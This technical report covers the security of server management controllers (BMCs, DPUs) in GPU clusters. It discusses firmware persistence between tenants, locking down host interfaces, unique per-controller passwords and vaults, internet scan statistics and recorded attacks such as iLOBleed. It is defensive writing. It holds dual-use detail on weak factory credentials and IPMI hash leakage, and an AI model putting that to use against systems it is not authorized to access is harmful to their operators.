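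They then returned the server and requested servers from another account until they received the same machine. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. The logs could reveal something about the previous customer, and a former customer who knew the password could more easily attack the next one. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne.

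Eclypsium chose a data center with few machines of that type to make it easier to get the same server back. An attacker wouldn't need to get it back, because malicious firmware could stay on the server until another customer rented it. Eclypsium didn't install malicious firmware, but the BMC had accepted an altered image, so a malicious one would probably have worked too.

IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. SC Media quotes IBM as saying that a BMC's limited memory and processing power make such attacks difficult, and that the company had found no sign of malicious use. The argument about processing power is weak, because a BMC needs very little of it to restart a server or attach a boot disk.

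IBM began reinstalling factory firmware on every BMC before giving the server to another customer, even if it already looked current. According to TechTarget's *Eclypsium*, IBM also erased the logs and generated new passwords. IBM said that each customer's BMCs were on a private network, separate from those of other customers and from unrented machines. This would make it harder for an implant on one customer's server to spread to another's.

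Some providers still pass machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up from scratch, which Nanos and colleagues list as a bad practice. An intruder's changes to a DPU's firmware or operating system can also remain, because reinstalling the server doesn't replace either one.

### Closing the paths, and what stops working

Each remedy closes only some of these paths, and most take away something that administrators use.

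| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the system interface | A server's administrator changing the BMC without a password | Update and configuration tools that run on the server |
| Filter the system interface | Dangerous commands, such as adding accounts | Tools that need the blocked commands |
| Fix the BMC to its dedicated port | The BMC appearing on the server's network | A backup path if the management cable or switch fails |
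| Put the DPU in zero-trust mode | The server taking control of the DPU | Updates and some measurements from the server |
| Reinstall BMC and DPU firmware between tenants | Changes left by the previous tenant | Time between rentals, and a BMC if an update fails |
| Isolate management ports | One hijacked BMC attacking others | Direct traffic between paired devices |

Moore's second recommendation, after disabling IPMI on the network, is to disable the system interface. He also suggests preventing the server's operating system from loading the drivers for these channels. That may help on a company's own servers, but a tenant with full rights can load the drivers again, so a provider has to change the setting on the BMC.

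Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* strongly recommends turning the KCS interface off if no program on the server needs it. But Lenovo's own XClarity Essentials tools need it, so an administrator has to turn it on before using them and off again afterwards, restarting the BMC each time for the change to take effect.

Filtering commands can preserve some of these functions. Intel provides three policies for the system interface on one generation of its controllers, including one that allows all commands during setup and one that denies them all. OpenBMC has an optional list of permitted commands, which an operator could use to let a monitoring agent read temperatures but not create accounts. The filter applies only to the system interface, so the operator also has to secure the internal network link and install BMC firmware that disables the memory bridges.

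Dell's lockdown mode can also interfere with maintenance. NVIDIA's *Known Issues in This Release* describes an appliance upgrade that fails at the BIOS step because lockdown is on. The workaround turns lockdown off through the server's internal network link, using the iDRAC password. Lockdown therefore doesn't necessarily close that link, and operators still have to keep the iDRAC password secret from the tenant.

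Fixing the network port is simpler. The operator selects the dedicated port, disables failover and checks both settings after every firmware update or reset. Losing the backup path is acceptable because a BMC that is briefly unreachable is safer than one that appears on a tenant's network. An alert when a BMC's hardware address appears on an in-band switch would catch mistakes.

Zero-trust mode can disable RShim and stop the server from updating the DPU's firmware or reading its hardware counters. Administrators then have to manage the DPU through its Arm system or BMC. The mode can't be turned on or off from the server's operating system, so a tenant can't undo it. Operators can choose the restrictions individually, so a DPU in this mode may still have RShim enabled. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, a change to RShim needs a power cycle, although the other restrictions take effect immediately.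 An operator who skips the power cycle may therefore hand over a server with the link still open.

Zero trust isn't available in NIC mode, so SuperNICs need another form of protection. NVIDIA's *SuperNIC Lockdown Key Management* describes how NICo locks each card with a key and checks the lock before giving the server to a tenant. NICo has to unlock the card for maintenance and lock it again afterward.

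Reinstalling firmware between tenants should cover the BMC, the server's UEFI and the DPU. For BlueField-3, NVIDIA's *Miscellaneous* describes a recovery process in which the DPU's BMC keeps clean copies of the UEFI and network-card firmware. This helps if the tenant has damaged the Arm system, but an operator can't rely on it if the tenant may also have taken over the DPU's BMC. Nor can an operator rely on a server BMC to install its own update if the tenant may have taken over that BMC. Blocking the tenant's access beforehand is therefore more reliable than cleaning up afterwards, though a provider should do both.

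NICo combines several of these measures, on the principle that "The machine is untrustworthy". It disables access to the BMC from inside the server and blocks the network route between the server and the BMC. Tenants can still use a text console through a service that checks that they are the server's current tenant. However, NVIDIA's *FAQs* now limit the protection inside the server to cases "where the platform supports" controls such as Dell's lockdown, so operators need to test each server model. NVIDIA's *Ingesting Hosts* also describes a setting that leaves lockdown off for an individual server. An operator who uses it to complete an upgrade has to restore lockdown before the next tenant arrives.

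## How should credentials be set across a fleet of controllers?

An operator should give every controller its own random password, store it in a password vault, and change it when anyone who has seen it leaves. Many clusters instead use one password for all their BMCs, because that is the quickest way to set up their management software.

### Why clusters end up with one password

Cluster software must log in to every BMC to switch servers on and choose what they boot from. In NVIDIA's designs this software is Base Command Manager (BCM), which NVIDIA (2025) runs on a pair of head nodes. An administrator can enter a BMC login in BCM at three levels: partition, which covers the whole cluster; category, which covers all servers of the same type; and device, which covers that device alone.

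NVIDIA's instructions mostly set credentials at the broader levels. *Cluster Bring Up*, written for BasePOD, sets a single username and password for all the servers that BCM manages. For GB200 and GB300 racks, *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* has installers confirm a BMC username, password and privilege level for the category. Operators who share a password do so for convenience, since BCM also accepts a different login for each server. NVIDIA's *Control Plane Node Entries* shows how to enter the unique password from a server's asset tag, and keeps the category setting for servers that share a password.

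Unique passwords make installation harder. In the same guide, installers create one "golden" server entry and clone it for the others. In the example for login servers, they enter the password before cloning, so each copy would presumably start with the first server's password. NVIDIA also lists wrong BMC credentials as a reason why a trial run of a firmware update fails.

NVIDIA's *Additional Information* tells installers to check that each compute tray's BMC has an account named "admin", and lists commands that create the account with an example password filled in. Installers who paste those commands unchanged give their trays a password that anyone can read in NVIDIA's documentation and that other companies may also be using.

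Other cluster software also encourages shared logins. ClusterVision's *Power (BMC) management* describes a tool that assigns one login to a group of servers. According to HPE's *Fresh Install*, installers of Cray systems set the BMC logins to the values that the management software expects.

### What one leaked password opens

Suppose an intruder recovers the password of one controller in a cluster of 1,000. The intruder can log in to all 1,000 if they share that password, but only to that one if every password is different.

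Leaks can come from a hijacked server, a discarded board or an exported configuration file. If, for illustration, each controller in a cluster of about 1,000 has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking its password, the chance of at least one leak each year is 63%. How the operator sets the passwords doesn't change that chance, but it greatly affects how much damage a leak does.

| How the operator sets passwords | Controllers one password opens | Average number exposed per year |
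|---|---|---|
| One for the whole cluster | 1,000 | 632 |
| One for each group of 100 | 100 | 95 |
| One for each controller | 1 | 1 |

Using one password per category helps, but much less than giving each controller its own. In a GPU cluster, it may hardly help because most servers belong to one category.

The security company Lava says stolen logins often work on several management interfaces in the same organization, according to Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*. Lava gives no figure. Moore found one organization's own password in 1,083 records of cracked logins, though a record may be an account rather than a separate device.

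### Factory passwords that nobody changed

A published factory password is worse than a shared one because an attacker can look it up instead of having to steal it. Moore found 3,065 devices still using a password that their vendor had set on every unit. Dell's was on 1,442 of them, AMI's (which ASRock also uses) on 1,138, Supermicro's and Lenovo's on 241 each, and Huawei's on three. The true numbers are higher, because he counted only devices where he observed the exact password.

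Rapid7 (2013) had already published three of those five passwords in a table. Of the seven products in that table, only HP's came with a different password on each unit. Supermicro has since started setting a different password on each unit too, so its 241 devices are probably older boards.

Unique factory passwords also stay in service for years. Moore recovered the passwords of 694 HPE controllers at 84 organizations and inferred from their pattern that they were still the factory ones. Eight-digit passwords made up 17.2% of those he cracked on HPE controllers and 0.22% on other vendors' products. Of the 686 different values, 679 appeared on only one machine, which is what you would expect from a factory but usually not from an administrator. He excluded 18 machines whose passwords looked like dates or repeated digits.

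| HPE controller | Administrator accounts tested | On the factory password | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLO 4 | 7,816 | 669 | 8.6% |
| iLO 5 | 4,185 | 1 | 0.02% |
| iLO 6 | 2,342 | 0 | 0% |
| Older or unidentified | 236 | 24 | 10.2% |

The 694 is a minimum because newer HPE servers may use HPE's other factory password format, which Moore's team hadn't fully searched. The figure therefore doesn't show that owners of newer servers change their passwords.

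Of these controllers, 490 were in blade servers, which slide into a shared enclosure. Administrators set up blades through the enclosure, so they may never log in to an individual controller. But 269 of the 694 were running the last firmware that HPE released for iLO 4, so somebody had kept those controllers up to date without changing the password.

GPU racks also contain controllers that people rarely log in to directly. NVIDIA's DPUs all ship with the same BMC password, which administrators must change at their first login. If an installer leaves a DPU's management port unplugged and nobody ever logs in, the default remains. For NVLink switches, NVIDIA's *Bring-Up* describes management software that starts with a default switch login, which NVIDIA recommends changing. On Cray systems, the BMCs of all high-speed network switches should have the same factory login, according to HPE's *change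 river bmc credentials*.

An operator should replace a factory password even if it is unique and hard to guess. Anyone who handles the server can read the password on its label, and Moore collected his samples partly from photographs in resale listings. The manufacturer's equipment has also held the password, because it sends it to the BMC during production.

### Keys and certificates that ship inside firmware

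Private keys built into the firmware stay the same even if an operator changes every password. When a manufacturer builds a private key into a firmware image, every unit that runs the image has the same key, and anyone who downloads the image can extract the key. Besides the 13,669 devices with a published private key, Moore counted 24,604 that still used the vendor's default certificate and 114 with a shared SSH host key. These groups may overlap.

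The effect of a leaked key depends on what the key is for. A stolen copy of a BMC's own key lets someone impersonate that BMC. A more serious problem affects AMI's Redfish software, which can accept a certificate from the caller as proof of identity. The private key that signs those certificates is in AMI's public firmware, so anyone can extract it and issue themselves a certificate. A BMC that still trusts AMI's key may accept that certificate. Moore also found the same key for setting up Dell controllers in four generations of iDRAC, but rated that risk as low.

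The operator can replace most of these keys during installation. Each BMC should generate a new private key and receive a certificate from the operator's own certificate authority, the server that signs certificates for the company's machines. The operator should also remove any vendor authority that the BMC trusts for logins. If the firmware doesn't allow this, only an update can fix the problem, and until then the ACLs must block unauthorized users from reaching the interface.

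Management software then has to check the certificates. NVIDIA's examples for changing a DPU's BMC password and for resetting the BMC on its IGX computers both turn this check off. Skipping it is hard to avoid when first connecting to a BMC, because nobody can verify a factory certificate. If an administrator copies the setting into everyday scripts, the scripts will send the password to any device that answers at the BMC's address.

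### Setting up a controller

A password vault is a server that encrypts passwords, releases each one only to authorized people and programs, and records every request. The operator's installation script can use the vault as follows.

1. Connect the controller to an isolated installation network and log in with the factory password.
2. Have the vault generate a random password and save it before changing anything on the controller.
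3. Set the new password and test it. Keep the factory password in the vault too, in case the controller resets.
4. Create the less privileged accounts, each with its own random password.
5. Replace the factory certificate and keys, and disable default accounts that nothing needs.
6. Enter the login in the cluster software for that device alone, then test a power command.

Saving the password first matters because the script may crash halfway through. If it changes the password on the BMC and then fails to save it, nobody can log in.

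BCM needs the logins to do its work, so it will hold a copy as well as the vault. An intruder with full control of a head node could probably obtain all of them, even if every one is different. A management gateway avoids this by keeping the passwords off the head node. An operator without a gateway can at least give BCM a less privileged login.

### Separate accounts for reading, control and administration

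BlueField's BMC has three usable privilege levels, which NVIDIA lists as user, operator and administrator. The telemetry collector needs user access, the head node needs operator access, and the firmware update server needs administrator access. With three accounts each, the 568 controllers in eight GB200 racks need 1,704 passwords, so the cluster operator has to automate password management.

NVIDIA's procedure complicates this division because BCM also installs firmware, and the "admin" account that NVIDIA has installers create has full privileges. An operator can give BCM the lower privilege level for daily use and change its login to an administrator account during planned maintenance. Changing the login takes some scripting, which the operator should test on one rack first.

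User-level accounts can also do damage. Moore found that on HPE's iLO 4 and iLO 5, they could make lasting changes to the identity data of a server's memory modules. On Dell controllers, the commands that manage the start-up disks require no higher privilege than reading a sensor. Both cases involve IPMI commands, and on BlueField, administrators can allow or block IPMI over the network for each account. The telemetry collector should use Redfish, with IPMI turned off for its account.

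### Changing passwords and removing access

Regularly changing long, random passwords does little to prevent guessing, but it limits how long a stolen password remains useful. Internet Computer's *BMC Password Reset Guide*, written for people who run servers for that blockchain network, says to change passwords after staff turnover and when a server returns from repair. It also says never to reuse a password across servers. An operator should also change a password when a tenant's rental ends, after any suspected intrusion, and each time a person views it. For passwords not changed for any of these reasons, a yearly change is probably enough.

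Some software can't change a BMC password while a job is running. ClusterVision's tool sets BMC logins only when a server boots, so every server that uses the old login has to restart after a change. If a job runs for weeks, the old password could stay in use that long. A script that logs in to the BMC and changes the password directly doesn't interrupt the job.

When a password changes, every program that uses it has to receive the new one at the same time. BlueField's BMC locks an account for ten minutes after ten failed logins in a row, according to NVIDIA's *Default Passwords and Policies*. A collector that tried an old password once a minute would lock its account within ten minutes. If the head node uses a separate account, the collector's failed logins won't lock it out too. The operator can also keep two administrator accounts on each BMC and change only one password at a time, so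 that the other account still works if something goes wrong.

Most engineers should never need to see a BMC password. They can log in to the gateway or jump host with their own account, and it can open the BMC session for them. With Redfish, the gateway can exchange the password for a session token and use that for later requests.

Giving each BMC its own password makes it much easier to remove someone's access when they leave. The operator first disables the person's own account, then checks the vault's records for BMC passwords they viewed. If they viewed twelve, only those twelve need changing. A shared password would have to be changed on all 1,000 controllers, and many operators would put that off. The operator also has to revoke any certificates or SSH keys the person held.

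### When the vault is unavailable

A vault can become a single point of failure. It may depend on the central login service, the company's name service or a storage system, any of which may be down when engineers need the BMCs. If the vault runs on the cluster it protects, a power cut could leave engineers without the passwords they need to restart the cluster.

The vault should therefore run on separate servers that the management network can reach, with a second copy elsewhere. The operator also needs an encrypted export of the passwords that engineers can open without the vault, and the key to that export should be kept in the safe that holds the emergency accounts. A script should replace the export after every password change, because an old export won't work for controllers whose passwords have changed since. Some vaults start locked after a power cut, and several people must enter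 parts of a key to unlock them, so the rehearsal for a complete outage should include unlocking the vault.

If all copies of the credentials are lost, someone has to reset each controller by hand. At ten minutes each, 568 controllers would take about 95 hours. Software on a server can often reset its own BMC's password, but not after the operator has closed the host interfaces. Closing them is still the right choice for servers with tenants, but it makes the backup of the credentials more important.

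### When a controller returns to its defaults

A factory reset removes the operator's passwords and usually other settings too. Lenovo's *bmc settings* says that a reset restores both the credentials and the network configuration to their defaults. NVIDIA's *User Management* says that a reset on IGX computers resets the login password and reloads the default configuration. If the default password is published, anyone who can reach the controller can then log in.

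Resets can also happen by accident. HPE warns that some iLO 5 and iLO 6 controllers may revert to factory defaults. Its new firmware delays a restart until a backup has finished, which suggests that interrupting the backup causes the reset. The firmware can't delay a power cut from a PDU, so HPE advises checking a log before unplugging a server. The notice lists iLO 5 version 3.16 as both affected and the fix, so a later version is the safest choice.

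A daily check can find controllers that have reset to factory settings. A script logs in to each controller with the password from the vault and raises an alarm if the login fails. The script should then try the factory password once, which won't trigger a lockout, and compare the IPMI, network port and certificate settings with the approved ones. An engineer can restore the controller quickly if the vault still has its factory password.

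### Limits on password length

NVIDIA requires every password on BlueField's BMC to have at least 12 characters and no more than 20, which is IPMI's limit. The sample password in NVIDIA's BasePOD instructions has 21 characters, and some BMCs could reject a password that long or, worse, shorten it without warning. Operators should use all 20 characters where they can, because an attacker with thousands of GPUs could try every possible 12-character password in a few years.

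BlueField also rejects passwords with more than four pairs of neighboring characters that are next to each other in the character table, such as "ab" or "21". A generator that picks 20 random letters and digits will break this rule about once in 4,500 times. NVIDIA's largest GB200 design has 4,608 DPUs, so an installation script would probably fail at least once there, even after passing every test on a single rack. The script should retry with a new password when this happens. It should also avoid accented letters and symbols, because IPMI measures password length in bytes and some of these characters take up more than one.

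### Central login or local accounts?

Many BMCs can check logins against a central directory such as Active Directory. Each engineer then uses their own account, the BMC's log shows who did what, and disabling an engineer's account removes their access everywhere. With local accounts, the operator needs a vault and scripts to do the same.

Besides depending on the directory during an outage, central login can expose company passwords. An engineer who logs in to a BMC this way usually sends it their company password, so an intruder who controls that BMC can capture the password and may gain access to far more than the management network. Some BMCs also store a password for querying the directory, which puts the same secret on every controller. The operator still has to manage local passwords, because each BMC needs a local account for emergencies.

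For a large cluster, it is better to identify people at the jump host or gateway and use local accounts on the BMCs behind it. A small team without a vault might reasonably choose central login on the BMCs, since the likely alternative is one shared password that nobody changes. In that case, the team should use separate accounts for the BMCs that give no access to other systems.

### Does each controller need its own username?

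Moore recommends a unique username as well as a unique password on every device, because an attacker has to name an account before IPMI returns the hash used to test password guesses. NVIDIA's *Changing the BMC Login* similarly tells DGX server owners to disable the default username and create a unique one.

A random username helps only while it stays secret. There are about 209 billion possible eight-letter names, and trying them all at 100 per second would take 66 years. But the response-time leak in the firmware that NVIDIA studied would reduce the search to at most 208 names, each tried enough times to measure the delay. Moore's team found that the status codes from HPE's iLO 4 reveal whether an account exists. An IPMI login also sends the username unencrypted, so anyone who can capture an administrator's traffic can read it.

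Unique usernames also cause practical problems. BCM can store a different one for each device, but NVIDIA's firmware procedure for GB200 trays relies on the name "admin". HPE warns that removing the built-in Administrator account on iLO 7 breaks the password recovery process. Operators should test recovery before they remove a default account from a whole fleet.

Moore's advice is worth following where IPMI has to stay on and the software can handle different usernames, because the vault can store a username as easily as a password. It adds little when IPMI is off. On GB200 trays, it makes more sense to keep the username "admin", turn IPMI off and rely on a random 20-character password.

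## How often are management interfaces exposed, and have attackers used them?

Two research teams scanned the internet for management controllers in 2026, and each found about 24,000 that will give anyone a code for testing password guesses offline. The public record contains only a handful of confirmed attacks, mostly on HPE servers, and how the intruders got in is unknown in most cases. Nobody has counted the GPU clusters whose management networks are open to tenants, office computers or the internet.

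### Lava's scan for IPMI

Lava searched for exposed BMCs on May 6, 2026, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It found 36,872 addresses that answered IPMI requests, and 24,650 of them (66.9%) returned at least one password-derived code before any login. The news site BTW Media warns against treating the 36,872 addresses as a count of servers or data centers. Several machines can share one public address, and an address can pass to a different owner after the scan.

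An attacker who has a code still has to guess the password, so Lava tested the codes against lists of weak and common passwords. At 6,240 addresses, the account with an empty username had a weak password. At 2,340, a named account such as ADMIN or root had a password from a public wordlist, and many of those passwords took only minutes to find.

According to Help Net Security, Lava estimated that wordlists and known factory formats would recover about a third of the passwords. The two groups above already make up 35% of the 24,650 addresses, if no address is in both. The estimate would then include almost none of Supermicro's easily searched factory passwords, although the company made more than half of the controllers. A patient attacker would probably recover well over a third.

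Lava recovered the factory passwords of two controllers at a GPU provider without logging in. The controllers had neighboring addresses, which points more to a gap in the company's firewall rules than to a single forgotten server, but two controllers at one company can't show how common such gaps are. Supermicro's large share of the results is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of its BMCs are in use and properly hidden. It may only mean that Supermicro sells a lot of servers to hosting companies.

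### A wider scan, and its decoys

Moore's team looked for other management equipment as well as BMCs. It searched Shodan for 79 classes of device and found 170,869 unique addresses. Its own scanner then probed 63 ports at each address, and 126,151 addresses answered.

| Type of device | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoys | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unclassified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
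| Console servers | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| PDUs | 875 | 0.7% |
| IP KVMs | 707 | 0.6% |
| Intel AMT, a remote-management feature of business PCs | 15 | 0.01% |

Decoys, or honeypots, are computers that imitate vulnerable devices so that their owners can watch attackers. The scanner used nine tests to identify them. For example, it flagged an address if its certificate contained the word "honeypot" or if it had 12 or more open ports. It also flagged an address that two makes of BMC seemed to share, although these could be two real servers behind one gateway. The team dropped two other tests because they flagged real devices that shared an address in this way. The figure of 22% is an estimate, because some of the flagged addresses may belong to real BMCs and a good enough decoy would have passed as one.

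Lava's total is less than half of Moore's for BMCs, mainly because Lava counted only IPMI. Moore's scan found Redfish at 84,765 addresses and IPMI at 40,634. Lava's count leaves out BMCs with IPMI turned off, though their login pages may still be on the internet.

Moore found 24,129 addresses that returned a password-derived code, and Lava found 24,650. This close agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams relied on Shodan and could have missed the same controllers.

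Even Moore's own totals vary with the scanning method. To compare the internet with company networks, he uses a slightly different internet total of 125,430 devices, of which 50,945 answered IPMI and 23,288 returned a code. In this count, 46% of IPMI devices returned a code, compared with 59% in the other. In a second presentation, Moore describes the public data as Shodan's results plus a scan of internet addresses for IPMI, which may account for some of the extra devices.

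Earlier figures also differ. Before the conference, runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* described a scan of more than 140,000 devices, in which three out of four internet-facing IPMI hosts leaked "passwords and system data", a broader category than password-derived codes. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports 86,000 BMCs on the internet and 120,000 devices on internal networks.

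In all of these versions, tens of thousands of controllers are on the open internet, so the differences hardly matter to an operator deciding whether to close a port. But they greatly affect any quoted percentage, because the same 24,129 addresses are 59% of the devices that answered IPMI and 19% of everything that answered the scan.

### Are controllers inside companies easier to attack?

The team ran the same tests on 130,448 devices from company inventories. Moore concludes that easily exploited weaknesses are more common there than on the internet, but part of the gap arises because he counts decoys in the internet total, even though the scanner skipped them and so couldn't find weaknesses in them. The company inventories contain no decoys. The table's middle column shows the internet figures after subtracting 27,796 decoys from the total.

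| Weakness | Internet, all devices | Internet, without decoys | Company networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a password-derived code | 18.6% | 23.9% | 47.4% |
| Easy to take over without credentials, using flaws already known | 2.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| The same, including the flaws Moore's team found | 22.9% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Uses predictable or fixed session numbers | 15.9% | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| Completes a login with cipher suite 0 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
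| Accepts an empty username | 6.0% | 7.7% | 2.5% |

The first three rows use the internet total of 125,430, and the others use 126,151. The middle column assumes that both totals include the same decoys.

Company networks are clearly worse for password-derived codes: 85% of their devices that answered IPMI returned one. They are also worse for flaws that were already public. But once the new flaws are included, the share of devices a stranger could easily take over is almost the same in both places.

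The two groups also contain different equipment. All but 18 of the company devices are BMCs, while about 15,000 of the internet devices are neither BMCs nor decoys. A fair comparison would use the same models in both groups, but Moore doesn't publish one.

Empty usernames are three times as common on the internet. This may matter less than it seems, because a BMC can accept an empty username but give it no privileges, and the scanner doesn't check for that by default. That would explain why 7,614 internet devices accept an empty username but Moore counts only 2,481 that a stranger could take over using known flaws.

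In his second presentation, Moore reports that the new flaws raise the share of controllers that are easy to take over from 12% to 30% on internal networks and from 8% to 21% on the internet. These figures include default and weak passwords, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above. They do support the narrower conclusion that internal controllers are no safer than exposed ones.

The internal sample isn't random. Moore calls it anonymized, and the devices presumably belong to customers of his company, runZero, which sells software for finding equipment on a network. These customers may be more careful than average, or they may be larger and have more old servers. Either way, operators can't count on a firewall around the management network to make up for poor settings behind it. An intruder who reached an average network in this sample could take data from almost half the controllers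 and use it to guess passwords.

### Has exposure fallen since 2013?

*Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski and Halderman, 2013) presented the best-known early count, a census by University of Michigan researchers. Moore summarizes it as 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable. The same year, Dark Reading reported that Moore had found around 300,000 servers online at serious risk of takeover. In November 2013, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* reported over 35,000 exposed Supermicro interfaces.

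| Date | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Exposed controllers, in the university census | About 100,000 |
| 2013 | Servers at serious risk of takeover | About 300,000 |
| November 2013 | Supermicro IPMI interfaces | Over 35,000 |
| May 2026 | Addresses answering IPMI, in Lava's scan | 36,872 |
| August 2026 | BMCs answering on any management port | 83,659 |

The trend in this table depends heavily on which counts are compared. The decline is 16% from the university census to Moore's 2026 BMC count, but 88% from Moore's 2013 figure to Lava's. The two general counts from 2013 differ by a factor of three, more than the census differs from either 2026 scan.

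Supermicro's figures are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Its controllers made up more than half of Lava's results, so Lava found between 18,000 and 37,000 of them, compared with more than 35,000 in 2013. The number may have fallen by half or barely changed. Either way, exposed controllers would be a smaller share of all servers if the total in use has grown.

HPE's numbers can be misread in the same way. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* reported 5,040 exposed iLO 4 controllers in 2018, based on a Shodan search. Eclypsium later counted 7,799 exposed HPE controllers, most of which didn't appear to have the latest firmware. Eclypsium's count isn't limited to iLO 4, and that difference in scope could account for the whole increase.

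DIVD's *Server Management Interfaces security issues* (2022) describes a Dutch volunteer group's campaign to find exposed interfaces worldwide and notify their owners, which should have reduced exposure. But Dan Farmer writes in *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* that the last IPMI specification dates from 2015 and that no revision has solved the protocol's problems. Any real decline in exposure would therefore have to come from operators hiding their controllers or turning IPMI off.

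Measuring a trend requires repeating the same scan for years and treating decoys the same way each time. Shadowserver, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, tracks exposed IPMI on a public dashboard. Its counts would show the direction of change better than comparing scans by different teams, though they don't include controllers that offer only Redfish.

### GPU clusters are missing from the figures

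None of these studies measures how many GPU clusters have a flat management network, or one that office computers can reach. Nanos and colleagues come closest. They found open BMC networks at GPU providers but don't say how many providers had them.

Internet scans usually can't show what an exposed controller's server is used for. Moore's team tried to find the server behind each exposed controller by combining its scan results with 3.45 billion records from Shodan and 2.2 million domain-name records. It succeeded for 2,758 of 87,735 controllers, or about 3%. Only four of those matches required a valid login. In 1,103 cases, an HPE controller returned the server's address without a login, so an intruder could make some of the same matches.

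The 130,448 devices in the internal sample also can't be taken as a count of controllers that office staff can reach, because Moore doesn't say where the scanner was on each company's network. If it was inside the management network, it would have reached every BMC even at a company whose isolation worked perfectly.

Much of the internal sample also seems older than a typical GPU cluster. Of the HPE controllers that returned a code for an administrator account, 54% were iLO 4, which HPE put in servers too old to buy for a new cluster. That share may overstate the age of the whole sample, because newer controllers may be less likely to return a code.

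Operators can measure their own clusters' exposure with OOBscan, the scanner behind the figures from Moore's team, which the team has released as free software with 116 checks. The operator should run it from outside the company, from an ordinary office computer and from a GPU server, because each position tests a different boundary. None of these three scans should find any controllers. A fourth scan, from inside the management network, should find every device in the inventory. That result confirms that the scanner works, and the scan may also find equipment that nobody recorded.

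OOBscan can also guess passwords and exploit some of the flaws it finds, so operators should limit who may run it. One setting turns off its login attempts. They should first run it on a single rack, since a scan sends unusual traffic to controllers with fragile software.

### The attacks on record

Attackers have had ready-made tools since at least July 2013, when Metasploit, a widely used security-testing toolkit, added modules for the main IPMI weaknesses. The US government issued an alert about those weaknesses the same month. Attacks have since become public, and researchers have documented some much better than others.

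In 2018, the Iranian researcher M Shahpasandi posted a screenshot of a ransom notice on an HPE server. The notice demanded two bitcoin for a tool to decrypt the server's files. According to iTnews, the attackers guessed the administrator's password over IPMI, and other researchers saw scans across the internet for iLO 4 controllers. The screenshot is good evidence that someone controlled the server's management interface, but it doesn't show how they got in.

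Attackers may also have used CVE-2017-12542, a flaw that let them bypass the iLO 4 login. Moore calls it the most exploited iLO bug and dates its use to 2017 and 2018. An owner who responded to the ransom notices by choosing a better password would still have been vulnerable to it until they updated the firmware.

Moore lists JungleSec, ransomware from 2018, among the attacks that used controllers to get access. His one-line entry doesn't identify the victims, the makes of controller or how the attackers got past the login, so it shows little more than that such a case occurred.

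The evidence for the iLOBleed implant is much stronger. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, announced it in December 2021 as the first known rootkit, or deeply hidden malware, in an HPE controller. According to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*, the company published an analysis of the infected firmware, with checksums and visible differences in the login page that other owners could look for. Moore reports that the implant could erase the server's disks on command.

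Amnpardaz had seen iLOBleed only in Iran, starting in 2020. The implant is well documented, but the number of victims is unknown. Neither Moore nor Critical Insight explains how the intruders installed it. They could have logged in over the network or gone through the server's own operating system, and only the network route would have required an exposed controller.

A ransomware group also breached another company in 2021, which led to a leak of source code for AMI's MegaRAC firmware. The leak made it easier for attackers to look for flaws in the firmware, though it wasn't itself an attack on any BMC.

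In 2025, CISA listed the AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085, officially confirming that attackers have exploited a BMC login bypass. The best-documented intrusion, by UNC3886, targeted routers rather than servers.

Lava's 2026 scan found the most recently reported case, an exposed iLO 4 with a ransom note in the security notice on its login page. The sender claimed to have encrypted the server's data and demanded 0.3 bitcoin. Help Net Security writes that nobody has confirmed the encryption. Someone had enough control of the BMC to edit the notice, but how they got that control is unknown. The date of the attack is also uncertain, because on a controller this old the note could have been there since the ransom campaign of 2018.

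### Are attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

Large extortion campaigns through BMCs have probably been uncommon. Criminals have had public tools since 2013 and thousands of exposed controllers with guessable passwords. Because a ransom attacker has to tell the victim about the attack, many more owners would probably have complained if criminals had used these tools on a large scale. Criminals may have easier ways to make money.

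Some ransom attacks through a BMC may have been attributed to another point of entry. An intruder who boots a server from virtual media and encrypts its disks produces the same result as other ransomware. If investigators examine only the disks, they won't find the BMC login and may blame a stolen password or a flaw in the operating system.

Quiet attacks, such as offline password guessing or an implant in the BMC, are much less likely to be discovered because they don't set off the usual alarms. Amnpardaz first saw iLOBleed in 2020 and announced it at the end of 2021, so owners elsewhere spent at least a year without knowing what to look for. TechSpot quotes Moore calling these controllers an "under-monitored, under-patched parallel attack surface". A speaker on an Eclypsium podcast says organizations tend to focus on flaws in the news, even though older ones can become more dangerous as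 attackers find new ways to use them.

Moore sees a sign of unreported attacks in his figures. Devices with previously known flaws are rarer on the internet than inside companies, and he attributes this to survivor bias, since the easiest targets have already gone from the internet. Only six of the 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory passwords were on the public internet, which fits this explanation.

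The same pattern would appear if owners had removed vulnerable controllers after a warning from a group such as DIVD, or if internet providers had blocked the IPMI port. Survivor bias is plausible, though it doesn't explain empty usernames well, because they are more common on the internet. It also can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how many attacks occurred.

Decoys could provide better evidence, since nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one. Moore's scan found 27,796, but some of the decoy programs his scanner recognizes imitate ordinary SSH servers or industrial equipment rather than BMCs, and a decoy on the internet can't record an attack inside a company. An operator could put an imitation BMC on each segment of the management network and raise an alarm when anything except an approved scanner connects to it. This would detect an intruder looking for other controllers,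 but not one who already has the password for a particular server.

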